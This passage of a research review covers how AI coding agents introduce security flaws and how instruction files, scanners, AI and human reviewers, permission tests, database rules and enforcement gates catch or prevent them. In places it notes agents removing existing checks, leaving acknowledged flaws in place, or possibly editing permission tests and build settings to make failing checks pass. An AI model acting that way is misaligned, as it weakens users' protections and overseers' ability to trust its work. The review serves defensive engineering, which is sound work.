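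This success doesn't extend to the harder kinds of authorization. In Codex's detailed results, the agent solved every missing authorization task securely without help. It produced no working code for the incorrect authorization tasks under any condition, so there was no working code to make more secure. Mass assignment had only one test task.

Guo and colleagues then tried PRECEPT on SusVibes tasks from established projects, and it made no significant difference. Codex with Qwen3.6 had a secure-and-correct rate of 6.9% without guidance, with principles learned from the short tasks, and with principles learned from other SusVibes projects. The test covered only 48 tasks and one fairly weak model, after a short period of learning, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it rules out an improvement anywhere near as large as the one on the short tasks.

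### When do instructions help?

Andročec suggests that instructions help more when an agent is choosing the defaults for a new application than when it is editing the logic of an existing one. This fits the results from the 400 new applications, where one paragraph of instructions removed a third of the findings, and from SusVibes, where neither hints nor learned principles made much difference.

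The experiment by Deng and colleagues fits this pattern less well, because its agents were adding features to existing projects and the production-ready request still cut the flaws from unstated requirements by three-quarters. Existing code therefore doesn't prevent instructions from working. The unstated requirements included hashing passwords and checking permissions on the server, which an agent can know about without studying the project. Whether general knowledge is enough to find the right protection may matter more than whether the agent starts from existing code.

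Guo and colleagues found some support for this when they examined 30 SusVibes tasks on which the agent's code worked but was still vulnerable. About half required knowing how the project enforces security, such as the permission rules in Wagtail, a system for managing website content. A general instruction to check permissions doesn't specify which of the project's functions performs the check or which users should pass it.

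Missing project knowledge doesn't explain the other half. In one task, from the template engine Jinja, Codex applied a relevant principle to the wrong part of the code. It followed the advice to escape the values of HTML attributes, but the vulnerability was in the attribute names, where a space lets an attacker add an extra attribute that runs a script.

In large projects, the agent may also lose track of the guidance. An agent made a median of 108 tool calls on a SusVibes task, compared with 9 on a short task. Codex never opened the security documents on 10 of the 30 vulnerable tasks, and it went back to one after starting to edit on only 4 of the other 20. Guo and colleagues plan to test whether showing the relevant principle at each edit would help.

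The need to discover a project's own rules is therefore a good partial explanation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much it matters. The SusVibes projects are far larger than a typical vibe-coded application, the tasks are features that human programmers got wrong, and the researchers tested weaker models. A better test would give one agent the same instructions for two equally difficult sets of tasks, one that requires following general security rules and one that requires following the project's own.

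### What to expect from a standing instruction file

Developers can save instructions in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session. This is a good place for the general requirements that worked in Andročec's experiments, but only those the application needs. For example, password rules for a site without accounts may lead the agent to build an unwanted login system.

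The file should also contain the project's own rules, written specifically enough to apply. "Enforce access control" leaves most of the work to the agent. For the billing application, a more useful entry would be:

```
When a route reads or changes an invoice, load the invoice with
get_invoice_for(current_account). Never look it up by number alone.
Support staff may open any invoice, but only through /admin routes.
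```

This follows the form of PRECEPT's principles, which specify where a rule applies, what the code must check and what must remain allowed. Leaving out what must remain allowed can break features. For example, a principle PRECEPT had learned for filling in templates also seemed to apply to a different kind of template, and Codex produced pages that greeted the user as "{Alice}". Entries like the invoice rule supply the information that general reminders lack, but no study described here has tested them in a large web project.

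An instruction to follow existing code is safer if it names a route that somebody has already reviewed. Otherwise, the agent may follow an insecure one.

Developers shouldn't expect an agent to record security lessons on its own. Guo and colleagues showed agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed the code in 86% of cases. In a new session, they wrote the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen it (27.5%). None of them had saved the lesson, although their memory features were on. When the researchers asked the agents to write a note, it helped with close variants of the same task but had no clear benefit on other tasks with the same type of vulnerability. Many of the notes described the specific functions that the agent had repaired, so a developer may need to rewrite them as general rules.

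Mistakes in the file can also cause vulnerabilities. In one live application that Deng and colleagues audited, `CLAUDE.md` contained an instruction to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and store the result in the code. The agent did so, and anyone who read the public repository could recover the key.

Even a good file of standing security instructions only makes a flaw less likely. With the most effective request in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, 11% of runs still had the flaw. If a developer gave an agent 20 independent tasks at that rate, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 90%. A standing file is therefore an easy way to reduce mistakes, but it can't guarantee that every invoice route checks ownership or that an agent won't remove an existing check to fix an error.

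## Which flaws do scanners, AI reviewers and human reviewers catch?

Scanners find many unsafe queries, exposed passwords and weak settings, but they miss most access-control flaws. In one test, an AI system that inspected every route found more than half of the known access-control flaws, although only about half of its reports were right. Experts who test by hand find flaws that scanners miss. Researchers know much less about which flaws ordinary code review catches, because they have mostly measured how long it takes and how often it ends in approval.

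### How static analysis follows data

Suppose an agent adds a search page to the billing application:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/search")
@login_required
def search_invoices():
    pattern = "%" + request.args["q"] + "%"
    sql = f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '{pattern}'"
    return jsonify([dict(row) for row in db.execute(sql)])
```

A static analyzer such as CodeQL or Semgrep has a list of sources, where untrusted data enters a program, and a list of sinks, where that data can do harm. Here the source is `request.args` and the sink is `db.execute`. The analyzer follows the search text from the source into `pattern`, then into `sql`, and reports an injection flaw when the text reaches the sink. It reports nothing if the data first passes through a step that makes it safe, such as conversion to a whole number.

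The same lists work for every application in a given language and framework, but the results still contain many false alarms. Duarte and colleagues ran CodeQL on the injection cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a set of artificial test programs with known answers. In Java, it flagged practically all of the unsafe cases but also 51% of the safe ones. The difference between these two rates was 49 percentage points in Java and only 18 in Python.

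The search page's query also doesn't limit the results to Alice's company, so she can search every customer's invoices. If the agent fixes the injection by passing `pattern` as a parameter, the unsafe path and the warning disappear, but Alice can still read everyone's invoices. An analyzer that traces data paths doesn't flag the missing condition, `AND account_id = ?`, because the omission doesn't create a path to trace.

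An analyzer could instead report every query that lacks an account condition, but it would also flag many safe ones, such as a query for a shared list of tax rates. Analyzers have some authorization rules, but according to Duarte and colleagues, these only check whether a route has a standard guard such as `@login_required`. The search page has such a guard, so these rules would not flag it.

### Why dynamic testing needs several accounts

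Dynamic testing can reveal a missing ownership check by repeating Alice's request for an invoice with Bob's cookie. Software can create the two accounts and send the requests, but whether Bob should receive the invoice depends on the application's rules. If Bob is an outside accountant for Alice's company, he may be allowed to see it. The tester also needs an account for every role. Some checks run only in a particular situation, such as when a customer requests a refund on a paid invoice, so the tester has to create that situation first.

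Without an account, a scanner can test only the public parts of an application. In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Khan (2026) reports that only an administrator could create users in the programs that managed user roles. The scanner had no administrator account, so it tested none of these programs as a logged-in user.

### Three methods on the same programs

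Khan's thesis applied static analysis, dynamic testing and manual testing to the same code. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote five small back ends five times, for a total of 75 programs. The back ends handled logins, user roles, file uploads, payments and webhooks (automatic messages from other services). The models wrote the code without an agent's tools.

| Method | Programs examined | Findings | Most common problems |
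|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 75 | 107 | Passwords and keys in the code, network settings |
| Dynamic testing | 75 | 161 | Crashes, error messages that reveal who has an account |
| Manual testing | 30 | 45 | Broken access control, errors in program logic |

The static analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged 61 of the 75 programs, but Khan rejected about a third of the alerts as false alarms, including some for queries that were already safe. Of the remaining 107 findings, 40 were passwords or keys written directly into the code.

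For the dynamic tests, Khan used Schemathesis, which reads a formal description of a program's endpoints and sends thousands of valid and malformed requests. Of its 161 findings, 70 were crashes and 24 were valid requests that a program rejected. Rejecting a valid request is a bug but hardly a vulnerability, so the total overstates the number of security flaws.

Khan then tested 30 programs by hand, choosing the three with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most for each task. In 22 of them he found 45 flaws, including some in programs where neither kind of scanner had found anything:

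- Some role-based programs let people register as administrators by adding `"role": "admin"` to the request.
- One payment program checked whether an order had already been paid, but two simultaneous requests could both pass the check and charge the customer twice.
- One upload program accepted a Windows program file if the sender left out the header that states the file type.
- One webhook program would send requests to any address a user supplied, including the server's own database port.

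The first of these is mass assignment, which Schemathesis didn't report because the formal description listed `role` as a permitted field. A tool that compares a program with its description can't detect that the description is unsafe. The flaw also shows that at least some of the role-based programs let people register, which conflicts with Khan's explanation for the scanner's lack of access.

The three totals don't show which method is best, since Khan tested fewer than half of the programs by hand and deliberately chose extreme cases. Andročec's small study of six applications, each built with and without security requirements, shows the overlap more clearly. Of the 75 confirmed findings, 28 came only from static analysis, 24 only from dynamic testing and 11 only from manual testing. More than one method found the other 12.

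Most of Andročec's findings were configuration problems, and some of these are visible only in the code or only in the running application, so the small overlap doesn't mean each method missed most of the flaws it was designed to find. But the scanners were a poor guide to which flaws were most serious. Their most severe alert, an SQL injection, was false. Andročec confirmed the worst real flaw, a signing secret in the code that let an attacker impersonate any user, only by forging a login token by hand.

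### Inspecting every route with ABSENTIA

ABSENTIA, which Duarte and colleagues released in October 2026, uses AI agents to look for missing and incorrect permission checks in source code. It works in four stages:

1. An agent identifies the application's framework, its database and login libraries, and how it decides who may see which records.
2. Two more agents work out how the code declares routes, reads requests, queries the database and checks permissions. Ordinary software then searches for these patterns and builds a map of every route and the code behind it.
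3. A separate agent inspects each route. It lists what the route should guarantee, such as "only the account that owns an invoice can read it", finds the code that enforces this, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. It reports a flaw only if it can describe such a request.
4. A final stage looks for routes that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

ABSENTIA found 19 of 30 access-control flaws disclosed in 2025 or later in 25 open-source applications. On the repaired versions, it wrongly reported two of the 19 again, leaving 17 clear successes. The test set, BAC-BENCH, shares its name with an unrelated set of 46 flaws in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*. Scores on the two sets aren't comparable because the second tests whether AI can repair flaws.

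With only 30 flaws, the detection rate of 63% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, but simpler methods found far fewer. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30, and an agent running the same model without a map found three. That agent could take up to 200 turns per application but used an average of 59, usually because it decided it had finished.

The researchers also added ABSENTIA's features one at a time. The last column of the table is the share of sampled reports that a second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed by reading the code.

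| Method | Known flaws found | Reports per test | Reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
| Separate inspection of every route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| Also requires a request that breaks a guarantee | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

Inspecting each route separately accounts for almost all of the improvement in detection. Requiring a specific request removed about a third of the reports without losing known flaws, but it's less clear whether the remaining reports were more accurate. A security researcher on the team checked a smaller sample without seeing Claude's answers and confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of those from the version without the requirement.

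Someone therefore has to read about 77 reports per application, and more than half of them may be wrong. ABSENTIA gives most reports its highest confidence rating, so the rating doesn't help decide which to read first. The researchers have not yet checked how many of the confirmed reports are new and serious.

ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. Three were on routes that its map left out, and for the other eight, an agent inspected the right route but did not report the flaw. Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 of the 27 flaws on mapped routes, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, the weaker open-weight model that ABSENTIA normally uses. Running ABSENTIA again helped less. In five runs on each of eight smaller test cases, it found four of the flaws every time, two sometimes and two never.

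A full inspection with ABSENTIA cost a median of $44 and as much as $316. After a code change, ABSENTIA can reuse its results for routes that the change doesn't affect, but these were typically only 37% of routes.

ABSENTIA can also find injection flaws. On the OWASP Benchmark, it flagged 85% of the unsafe Python cases and wrongly flagged 42% of the safe ones. With Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 95% of the unsafe cases and 14% of the safe ones, at about six times the cost. AI reviewers can therefore do some of the work of a static analyzer, but they cost much more to run.

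### False alarms and changing results

Early AI reviewers raised mostly false alarms in a 2025 test by Semgrep, a company that sells a static analyzer. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep asked the two agents to find six kinds of flaw in 11 large Python web applications. Its researchers checked all 445 reports by hand and found that only 14% of Claude Code's and 18% of Codex's were correct.

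Claude Code did best at finding places where users could open other people's records, with 13 correct reports out of 59. It did worst at SQL injection, with 2 out of 38. Codex found no real flaws of either kind, but 8 of its 17 reports of path traversal were correct. Identical runs could also give very different results, and on one application, three runs with the same prompt produced 3, 6 and 11 reports. Semgrep suggests that the agents lost details when they summarized large amounts of code to fit their context windows.

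Those agents used Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are now old. In 2026, GitHub's Security Lab described a more structured system built on newer models. It first divides a repository into components and records what each one does and what its users are allowed to do. A model then suggests flaws that each component might have. The model checks every suggestion in a new conversation, where it must give a realistic attack and the exact lines of code involved.

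GitHub ran this system on 40 repositories, most of them web applications with many users. The model suggested 1,003 possible flaws and decided that 139 were real, or 91 without duplicates. GitHub's researchers then checked these 91 by hand:

- 20 (22%) were false alarms.
- 52 (57%) had too little impact to report.
- 19 (21%) were serious enough to report.

This false-alarm rate is far below the 82% to 86% in Semgrep's test, although the applications and methods were different. One of the flaws GitHub found let people log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat with any password. The code started a password check but didn't wait for the result, and JavaScript treated the unfinished check as "true". A reviewer could easily overlook this because the code calls the right function.

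Of the 139 flaws that the model accepted, 38 involved access control, the largest category. It rejected all nine of its own suggestions of SQL injection. Well-maintained projects may have few injection flaws left, since developers can already find them with scanners. When a flaw is rare, even a good reviewer's reports of it will contain many false alarms. This could explain why AI reviewers appear better at access control than at injection, both in these results and in Semgrep's.

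GitHub recommends running the system more than once, perhaps with different models, because a second run can give completely different results. But repeated review uses a lot of computing. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, the four AI audits of each live application used about 14 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per application, and 2.85 billion in total.

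### Do agents recognize their own mistakes?

Sun and colleagues found that agents can often find a flaw they have just introduced in C or C++ code when asked. The researchers asked in the same conversation and counted an answer as correct only if it identified the specific vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%, an average of 69.9%.

Unprompted warnings about the vulnerability appeared in 11.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's final messages and 5.9% of Claude Opus 5's, but in none from GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 or GPT-6 Astra.

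*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result for C and Python code that a mathematical proof tool had shown to be vulnerable. The researchers gave 89 of these samples back to the models that had written them, and the models recognized 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. CodeQL detected none of the full set of 90.

Both experiments used only vulnerable code, so they don't measure how often a model would report a flaw in safe code. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain a flaw and a reviewer catches 70% of them, giving seven correct warnings. If it also flags 20% of the 90 safe changes, it gives 18 false warnings, and only 28% of its warnings are correct. The 70% figure may also be too high for access control, because the correct ownership rule may not appear in the code, whereas a memory error usually does.

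Asking the agent directly for a separate review can still help because finding bugs is then its only task. While writing a feature, the agent is trying to make it work and fit the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues suggest that makers of coding agents add a review stage after the code is written, but they did not test whether the agents would then repair their mistakes.

The self-check in the experiment by Deng and colleagues was a weaker kind of review and barely reduced the number of returning flaws. The instruction to "review your changes" was part of the original request and didn't mention security, so an agent could follow it by confirming that the feature worked. The self-check made no difference to flaws from requirements the user hadn't stated. An agent that doesn't consider who should see an invoice while writing the code may not consider it while checking either.

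Agents in the same experiment also sometimes acknowledged a risk but left the flaw in. A review step therefore needs to include a specific question about security, and somebody has to check that the agent acts on the answer.

### How people review agents' pull requests

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how people handled 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. It identified 1,293 that were about security, such as those that fixed a vulnerability or added a login feature. The table compares the pull requests that people had merged or rejected.

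| | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| Median time until closed | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes |
| Average number of comments | 2.5 | 1.0 |

People seem to review security changes more carefully, but much of the difference in merge rates between agents' security-related pull requests and their other ones comes from size. The researchers measured size by the length of the description and found no significant difference in merge rates among small and medium pull requests. Among large ones, people merged 53.4% of those about security and 60.2% of the others. In the same projects, people merged 79.2% of security-related pull requests by humans, but the researchers did not match these to agents' pull requests of similar size.

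The seven-minute median measures the time until a pull request closes, not the time someone spends reading it. A few busy projects also have a large effect on the median, and one repository contributed 8,913 pull requests. Even so, seven minutes is very little time to review a change that affects several parts of an application.

The study doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers catch, and it groups pull requests by stated purpose rather than risk. If an agent adds a PDF download for invoices but omits the check that the user owns the invoice, its pull request will probably count as an ordinary feature. The flaws that agents introduce by accident may therefore be most common in the group that people approve fastest.

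In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Semgrep reported a possible flaw in 11.1% of the Cursor pull requests that reviewers accepted and 20.0% of those they rejected. The paper does not show that reviewers rejected any pull request because of the possible flaw.

The evidence on leaked passwords and keys is more direct. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 workshop poster by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, searched high-risk files in about 4,000 agent pull requests and found 74 genuine secrets. Only 14 led to a warning, in each case from an automated tool. The poster concludes that automated tools and human reviewers missed the other 60, or 81.1%. But a chart labels those 60 as "silently removed", so people may have noticed some of them and deleted them without commenting. Human developers had introduced about two-thirds of the 74 secrets, even though the pull requests belonged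 to agents.

Wang and colleagues report that flaws written by AI last longer in projects where human review is shallow. The finding is plausible, but it depends on how well their detector separates AI-written code from human code, and it doesn't show how many flaws reviewers catch.

None of these studies gives a detection rate for missing permission checks. To measure one, researchers could plant known flaws in agents' pull requests, ask experienced developers to review them, and record how many flaws the developers find and how long they take. The researchers would also need to include safe changes to count false alarms.

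### Which methods have found which flaws?

The table combines results from different tests, so the numbers in a row are not always comparable. "No evidence" means that none of the studies described here tested the method on that flaw. Ordinary code review has no column because the only figures for it concern secrets.

| Type of flaw | Static analysis | Dynamic testing | AI review | Manual testing by experts |
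|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong permission check | 0 of 30 | Needs several accounts; no detection rate | 19 of 30 when inspecting every route; 3 of 30 when working freely | Found some; no detection rate |
| Injection | Nearly all Java test cases, with many false alarms; weaker in Python | No detection rate; one serious false alarm | 85% of Python test cases and all Java ones, with many false alarms | No detection rate |
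| Mass assignment | Missed cases that an expert found | Missed cases that an expert found | No evidence | Found several; no detection rate |
| Unsafe deserialization | Found some; no detection rate | No evidence | 17 suspected cases, none confirmed | No evidence |
| Passwords and keys in code | Found 40 in 75 programs | No evidence | Found 74 in about 4,000 pull requests | Showed that attackers could use some to forge logins |
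| Simultaneous requests that bypass a check | Missed cases that an expert found | Missed cases that an expert found | No evidence | Found two |
| Crashes caused by unexpected input | Found missing error handling | Found 70 | No evidence | Found some that scanners missed |

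## Which tests and enforced rules keep protections in place?

Developers can guard an application against an agent's later changes by testing every route's permissions each time the code changes. They can also have the framework or the database enforce rules that a single handler might omit. The case for these measures rests mostly on engineering judgment. In the one experiment described here that compared automatic gates, a static analyzer kept the number of flaws it detected from rising but didn't stop a model from removing other protections.

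### A permission test for 40 routes

Suppose the billing application has 40 routes, counting reading an invoice and deleting it as separate routes. Its developers choose five callers:

- someone who hasn't logged in;
- Alice, who created invoice 1042;
- Dan, her colleague;
- Bob, an ordinary user at another company;
- Erin, an administrator at Alice's company.

For each route, they record whether the server should accept the request from each caller. This gives 40 × 5 = 200 expected answers, including these:

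| Request | Not logged in | Alice | Dan | Bob | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1042 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Edit invoice 1042 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Delete invoice 1042 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends keeping such a table in a file that both people and programs can read, and testing the application against it before each release. According to the guide, most authorization problems occur when developers add or change features without working out the effect on permissions.

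The guide's sample code tests only the routes listed in the file, so it would never test a route that an agent added without listing it. A second test can close this gap by comparing the file with the application's own list of routes. In Flask, the two tests could look like this:

```python
def test_every_route_has_an_entry():
    actual = {
        (method, rule.rule)
        for rule in app.url_map.iter_rules()
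        for method in rule.methods - {"HEAD", "OPTIONS"}
    }
    assert actual == set(EXPECTED)

@pytest.mark.parametrize("caller", CALLERS)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", EXPECTED)
def test_permission(route, caller):
    status = request_as(caller, route).status_code
    if caller in EXPECTED[route]:
        assert status == 200
    else:
        assert status in (401, 403, 404)
```

`EXPECTED` lists the callers that each route should accept. `request_as` creates a new invoice for Alice, logs in as the caller and sends the request. The project's build automatically runs both tests on every change before anyone can merge it.

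Suppose an agent adds the PDF download without an ownership check. The build fails because the new route has no entry in the permission file. The agent adds one with the same callers as the invoice page, which brings the total to 205 expected answers. The build fails again because Bob can download Alice's invoice. The agent adds the account condition to the query, and all the tests pass. The reviewer then sees one new line in the permission file, which is much easier to judge than the whole change.

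The same tests would catch an agent that deleted a permission check while simplifying the code or left older routes without a login check. They would also catch checks that are too strict, because they verify that Alice can still open her own invoice.

Tests with only the five callers above would miss the earlier mistake that let Carol, an administrator at another company, delete invoices belonging to Alice's company, because Bob isn't an administrator and Erin is allowed to delete the invoice. Adding Carol as a sixth caller would catch the mistake, but would require 40 more expected answers.

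#### Checking the data as well as the response code

A response code doesn't always show whether data is safe. Bob is allowed to use the invoice search page, so the server should accept his request, but the results must not include Alice's invoices. A faulty handler could also delete an invoice and then return a refusal.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* describes stronger tests for both cases. To test reading, the researchers put a unique, unguessable marker in the victim's record and check whether it appears in the response to the attacker. To test writing, they check the database for the attacker's change. Each test creates the data it needs and restores the original state afterwards, so one test's deletion can't change another's result.

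For the billing application, the developers could put a marker in the memo of Alice's invoice, then search for it as Bob. They would need a separate test for mass assignment, since Alice may edit her profile but not her role.

#### Who decides the expected answers?

The permission test doesn't check whether the recorded policy is right. If the file wrongly lists Bob as a permitted caller, the test passes even though he can read Alice's invoices. A person who knows the business therefore has to approve the expected answers, even if an agent drafts them.

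Models can write access control policies that look complete but don't enforce the intended rule. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that turned written policies into code in one attempt, as a baseline for the paper's own system. Among policies that were supposed to deny access, 62.5% had incorrect denial rules. Among policies that depended on ownership, 60% lacked the ownership condition. A syntax check can't detect these errors, because the code is valid.

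An agent may also edit the permission file to make a failing test pass. Most code-hosting services can require a particular person's approval for changes to chosen files. That requirement should cover the permission file, the tests and the build settings that run them, since an agent could bypass the check by changing any of the three.

### Rules that don't depend on each handler

A permission test detects a missing check, and a structural defence reduces the harm a missing check can do. An agent with enough access can still undo a structural defence, so somebody needs to approve any changes to it.

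| Component | Structural defence | What an agent could still do | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Refuse every request unless the route declares who may use it | Declare a private route public | The person responsible for the permission file |
| Database rows | Row-level rules | Disable a rule, loosen it or use a database login that bypasses it | The person responsible for the database |
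| Queries | A query function that refuses text assembled from user input | Call the database library directly | A reviewer who understands injection |
| Object mapping | An explicit list of permitted fields | Add a sensitive field or permit them all | Somebody who knows who may change each field |
| Deserialization | A data-only format such as JSON | Switch to pickle or install a package that uses it | A reviewer who understands deserialization |

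An application with a single developer may have nobody else to approve these changes. If that developer can't judge them, the platform's defaults matter even more.

#### Row-level rules in the database

Row-level rules work even when a handler omits the ownership check. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) explains that PostgreSQL and SQL Server automatically add the rule's condition to each query. The billing application's middleware could tell PostgreSQL which account the user belongs to, and a rule could then limit access to that account's invoices:

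```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_account ON invoices
USING (account_id = current_setting('app.account_id')::int);
```

The handler can now look up an invoice by number alone, and the database will still return it only to the account that owns it. If the middleware fails to set an account, the query produces an error instead of somebody else's invoice. But the middleware must take the account number from the logged-in session. If an agent changes the middleware to read the account number from the request, Alice can enter another account's number and see its invoices.

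An agent can also bypass the rule by changing the application's database login. PostgreSQL's `BYPASSRLS` attribute lets a login see every row, which is useful for backups and reports. In an example from *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to write an extension that circumvented row-level rules for a reporting account, and suggested this attribute instead. The paper gave the answer full marks for safety. But setting the same attribute on the login that serves customers' requests would make every row-level rule useless. PostgreSQL also exempts a table's owner from these rules by default, so the application should connect with a separate, less powerful login.

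Some agents have tools that can make such changes. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build complete web applications, lists 11 tools for managing a Supabase database. One runs any SQL command, another changes the database's structure, and a third reports problems such as missing row-level rules. An agent with all three could find and add a missing rule, or remove a rule that was causing an error. A safer arrangement lets the agent change a test database freely but requires a person to approve each change before it reaches the live one.

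#### Queries, fields and data formats

A type checker can catch unsafe database queries before the program runs. Python's `LiteralString` type is for text written in the program itself. If the query function accepts only this type, a checker that supports it will reject a query with a customer's search text pasted into it. The agent can still silence the checker with a comment or call the database library directly, so the build should report both.

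The build can also search for new uses of pickle or of settings that permit every field. These searches are simple, but they won't find pickle used inside a package. They also won't flag the addition of `status` to a list of permitted fields, which would let customers mark their own invoices as paid.

#### A gate outside the model

A developer can enforce these rules in a program that the model can't bypass. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* recommends that a risk the agent has noticed but not fixed should stop the task from finishing, instead of being left as a warning or a comment.

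*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) demonstrates a gate of this kind for GitHub Copilot. The gate stops the agent from sending code to a shared repository until security scans have passed. The scans must cover the latest edits, so the agent can't add unsafe code after running them. However, the gate would still let through any vulnerability that the scans didn't detect, such as a missing ownership check.

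### What happened when researchers compared gates

Chen and colleagues tested several gates in the revision experiment described earlier, in which models revised small programs ten times. For this comparison, GPT-5 Nano made the revisions. The researchers also tested their own system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, which accepts a revision only if it passes four checks:

1. The program still passes its functional tests.
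2. Semgrep reports no increase in serious flaws.
3. The revision doesn't add or delete too many lines.
4. The program's important security elements are still there.

The system finds these elements by searching for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and for code that denies access or uses parameterized queries. It also traces backwards from dangerous operations to find checks with less obvious names. If a revision removes an important element, the system rejects it and gives the model the reason. The model can move a protection if the system confirms that it still has the same effect.

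The table shows how often security got worse. Hidden degradation is the share of revision chains that ended with more weaknesses of types Semgrep doesn't detect, according to a separate review by Claude Opus 4.5.

| Protection | More serious Semgrep findings | Hidden degradation | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security instructions | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
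| Model criticizes and rewrites its code | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Semgrep gate | 0.0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Functional tests only | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Functional tests and Semgrep | 0.0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0.0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zeros for Semgrep are unsurprising, because those gates rejected any revision that increased its count. The hidden degradation is more informative, because about a fifth of the chains with the Semgrep gate lost other protections even though Semgrep's count did not increase.

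#### Did the scanner gate make security worse?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the Semgrep gate caused additional harm because passing the scan may lead a model to attempt larger changes. The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports percentages but not how many chains the reviewer examined. If the reviewer examined all 96, hidden degradation occurred in 20 chains with the gate and 12 without it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The percentages would also fit 48 chains, which would make the evidence even weaker.

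The amount of code changed doesn't support the explanation either, since the model added or deleted nearly the same number of lines with the Semgrep gate as with no gate. Combining Semgrep with functional tests also brought hidden degradation back to 12.5%, the same as with no protection. The experiment shows that a scanner gate isn't enough, but it gives developers little reason to remove one.

#### How strong is the result for SCAFFOLD-CEGIS?

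The drop from 12.5% to 2.1% is more convincing, since it would be a drop from 12 to 2 of 96 chains. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS also allowed more code to change than the gate with tests and Semgrep did, so it didn't achieve its result simply by blocking most edits.

Protecting security elements is the most plausible reason for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because SCAFFOLD-CEGIS also limits the size of changes and gives the model lessons from earlier failures. The researchers tested versions without some of these parts but didn't report hidden degradation for those versions.

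An AI reviewer also decided what counted as hidden degradation, and people confirmed only the three cases that the paper describes in detail. The reviewer may have counted the deletion of a redundant check as a security loss. Because SCAFFOLD-CEGIS is designed to prevent such deletions, its advantage against real attacks could be smaller than the measured one.

The system completed only 77.1% of the requested tasks, compared with 100% when nothing could reject a revision. The lessons from earlier failures raised the success rate of retries from 23.2% to 52.7%.

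All of the programs were single files of 25 to 392 lines that already had defences. In a real web application, a gate that preserves existing checks would not protect a new route written without any. It could also miss a validation function that kept its name but no longer checked anything. A permission test would catch some of these failures because it tests the application's behaviour rather than its function names.

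### Can AI systems repair broken access control?

A gate that finds a missing permission check is more useful if an agent can then fix the flaw. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, from October 2026, tested such repairs on 46 real flaws in six web applications. Each system received a description of the flaw and the steps of the attack. A repair counted only if it blocked the attack and left legitimate use working.

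| System | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one response each | 37.7% |
| The same models, with errors returned when a patch couldn't be applied | 51.2% |
| The same models, also able to request files | 66.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |

Single responses scored low partly because more than a third of their patches had formatting errors, such as a wrong line count, and the researchers couldn't apply them to the code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 30.4% of the time in one response and 75.4% with both aids, almost as often as Claude Code with the same model. The gap between Claude Code and Codex amounts to about one flaw in 46, which is too small to show which agent is better.

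These scores measure repair after somebody has found the flaw and explained how to exploit it. An agent that also had to find the flaw would do worse. Most of the flaws became public around 2022, so the official fixes may also have been in the models' training data, although the models' patches were rarely close copies.

The most common fault in the models' patches was enforcing the wrong policy, which affected 23.4% of the patches that applied and built, while 6.0% put the check in the wrong place. Of the 810 patches that failed the tests, most left the attack possible, but 169 blocked the attack and broke legitimate use. A security test that tried only the attack would have accepted all 169.

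People make the same mistake, and five of the official fixes failed at least one of the researchers' tests. One was meant to stop patients from opening each other's appointments in OpenEMR, a medical records system. The fix searched a list of the patient's own appointments but treated a match at position 0, the first in the list, as "not found". Some patients therefore couldn't open their own appointments, and the error remained for almost two years. Another OpenEMR fix used the wrong name for a permission and locked doctors out of prescriptions. A table of who should have access would help catch such errors if the tests based on it included the first appointment in the list and a doctor's account.

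Some AI patches were better than the official ones. In Apache InLong, a tool for moving data between systems, the official fix added a missing check for deleting, stopping or restarting a data source. Several models also protected a separate "force delete" function, which the researchers confirmed was still vulnerable more than three years after the first flaw became public. InLong's developers then fixed it.

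### Repairs that break other protections

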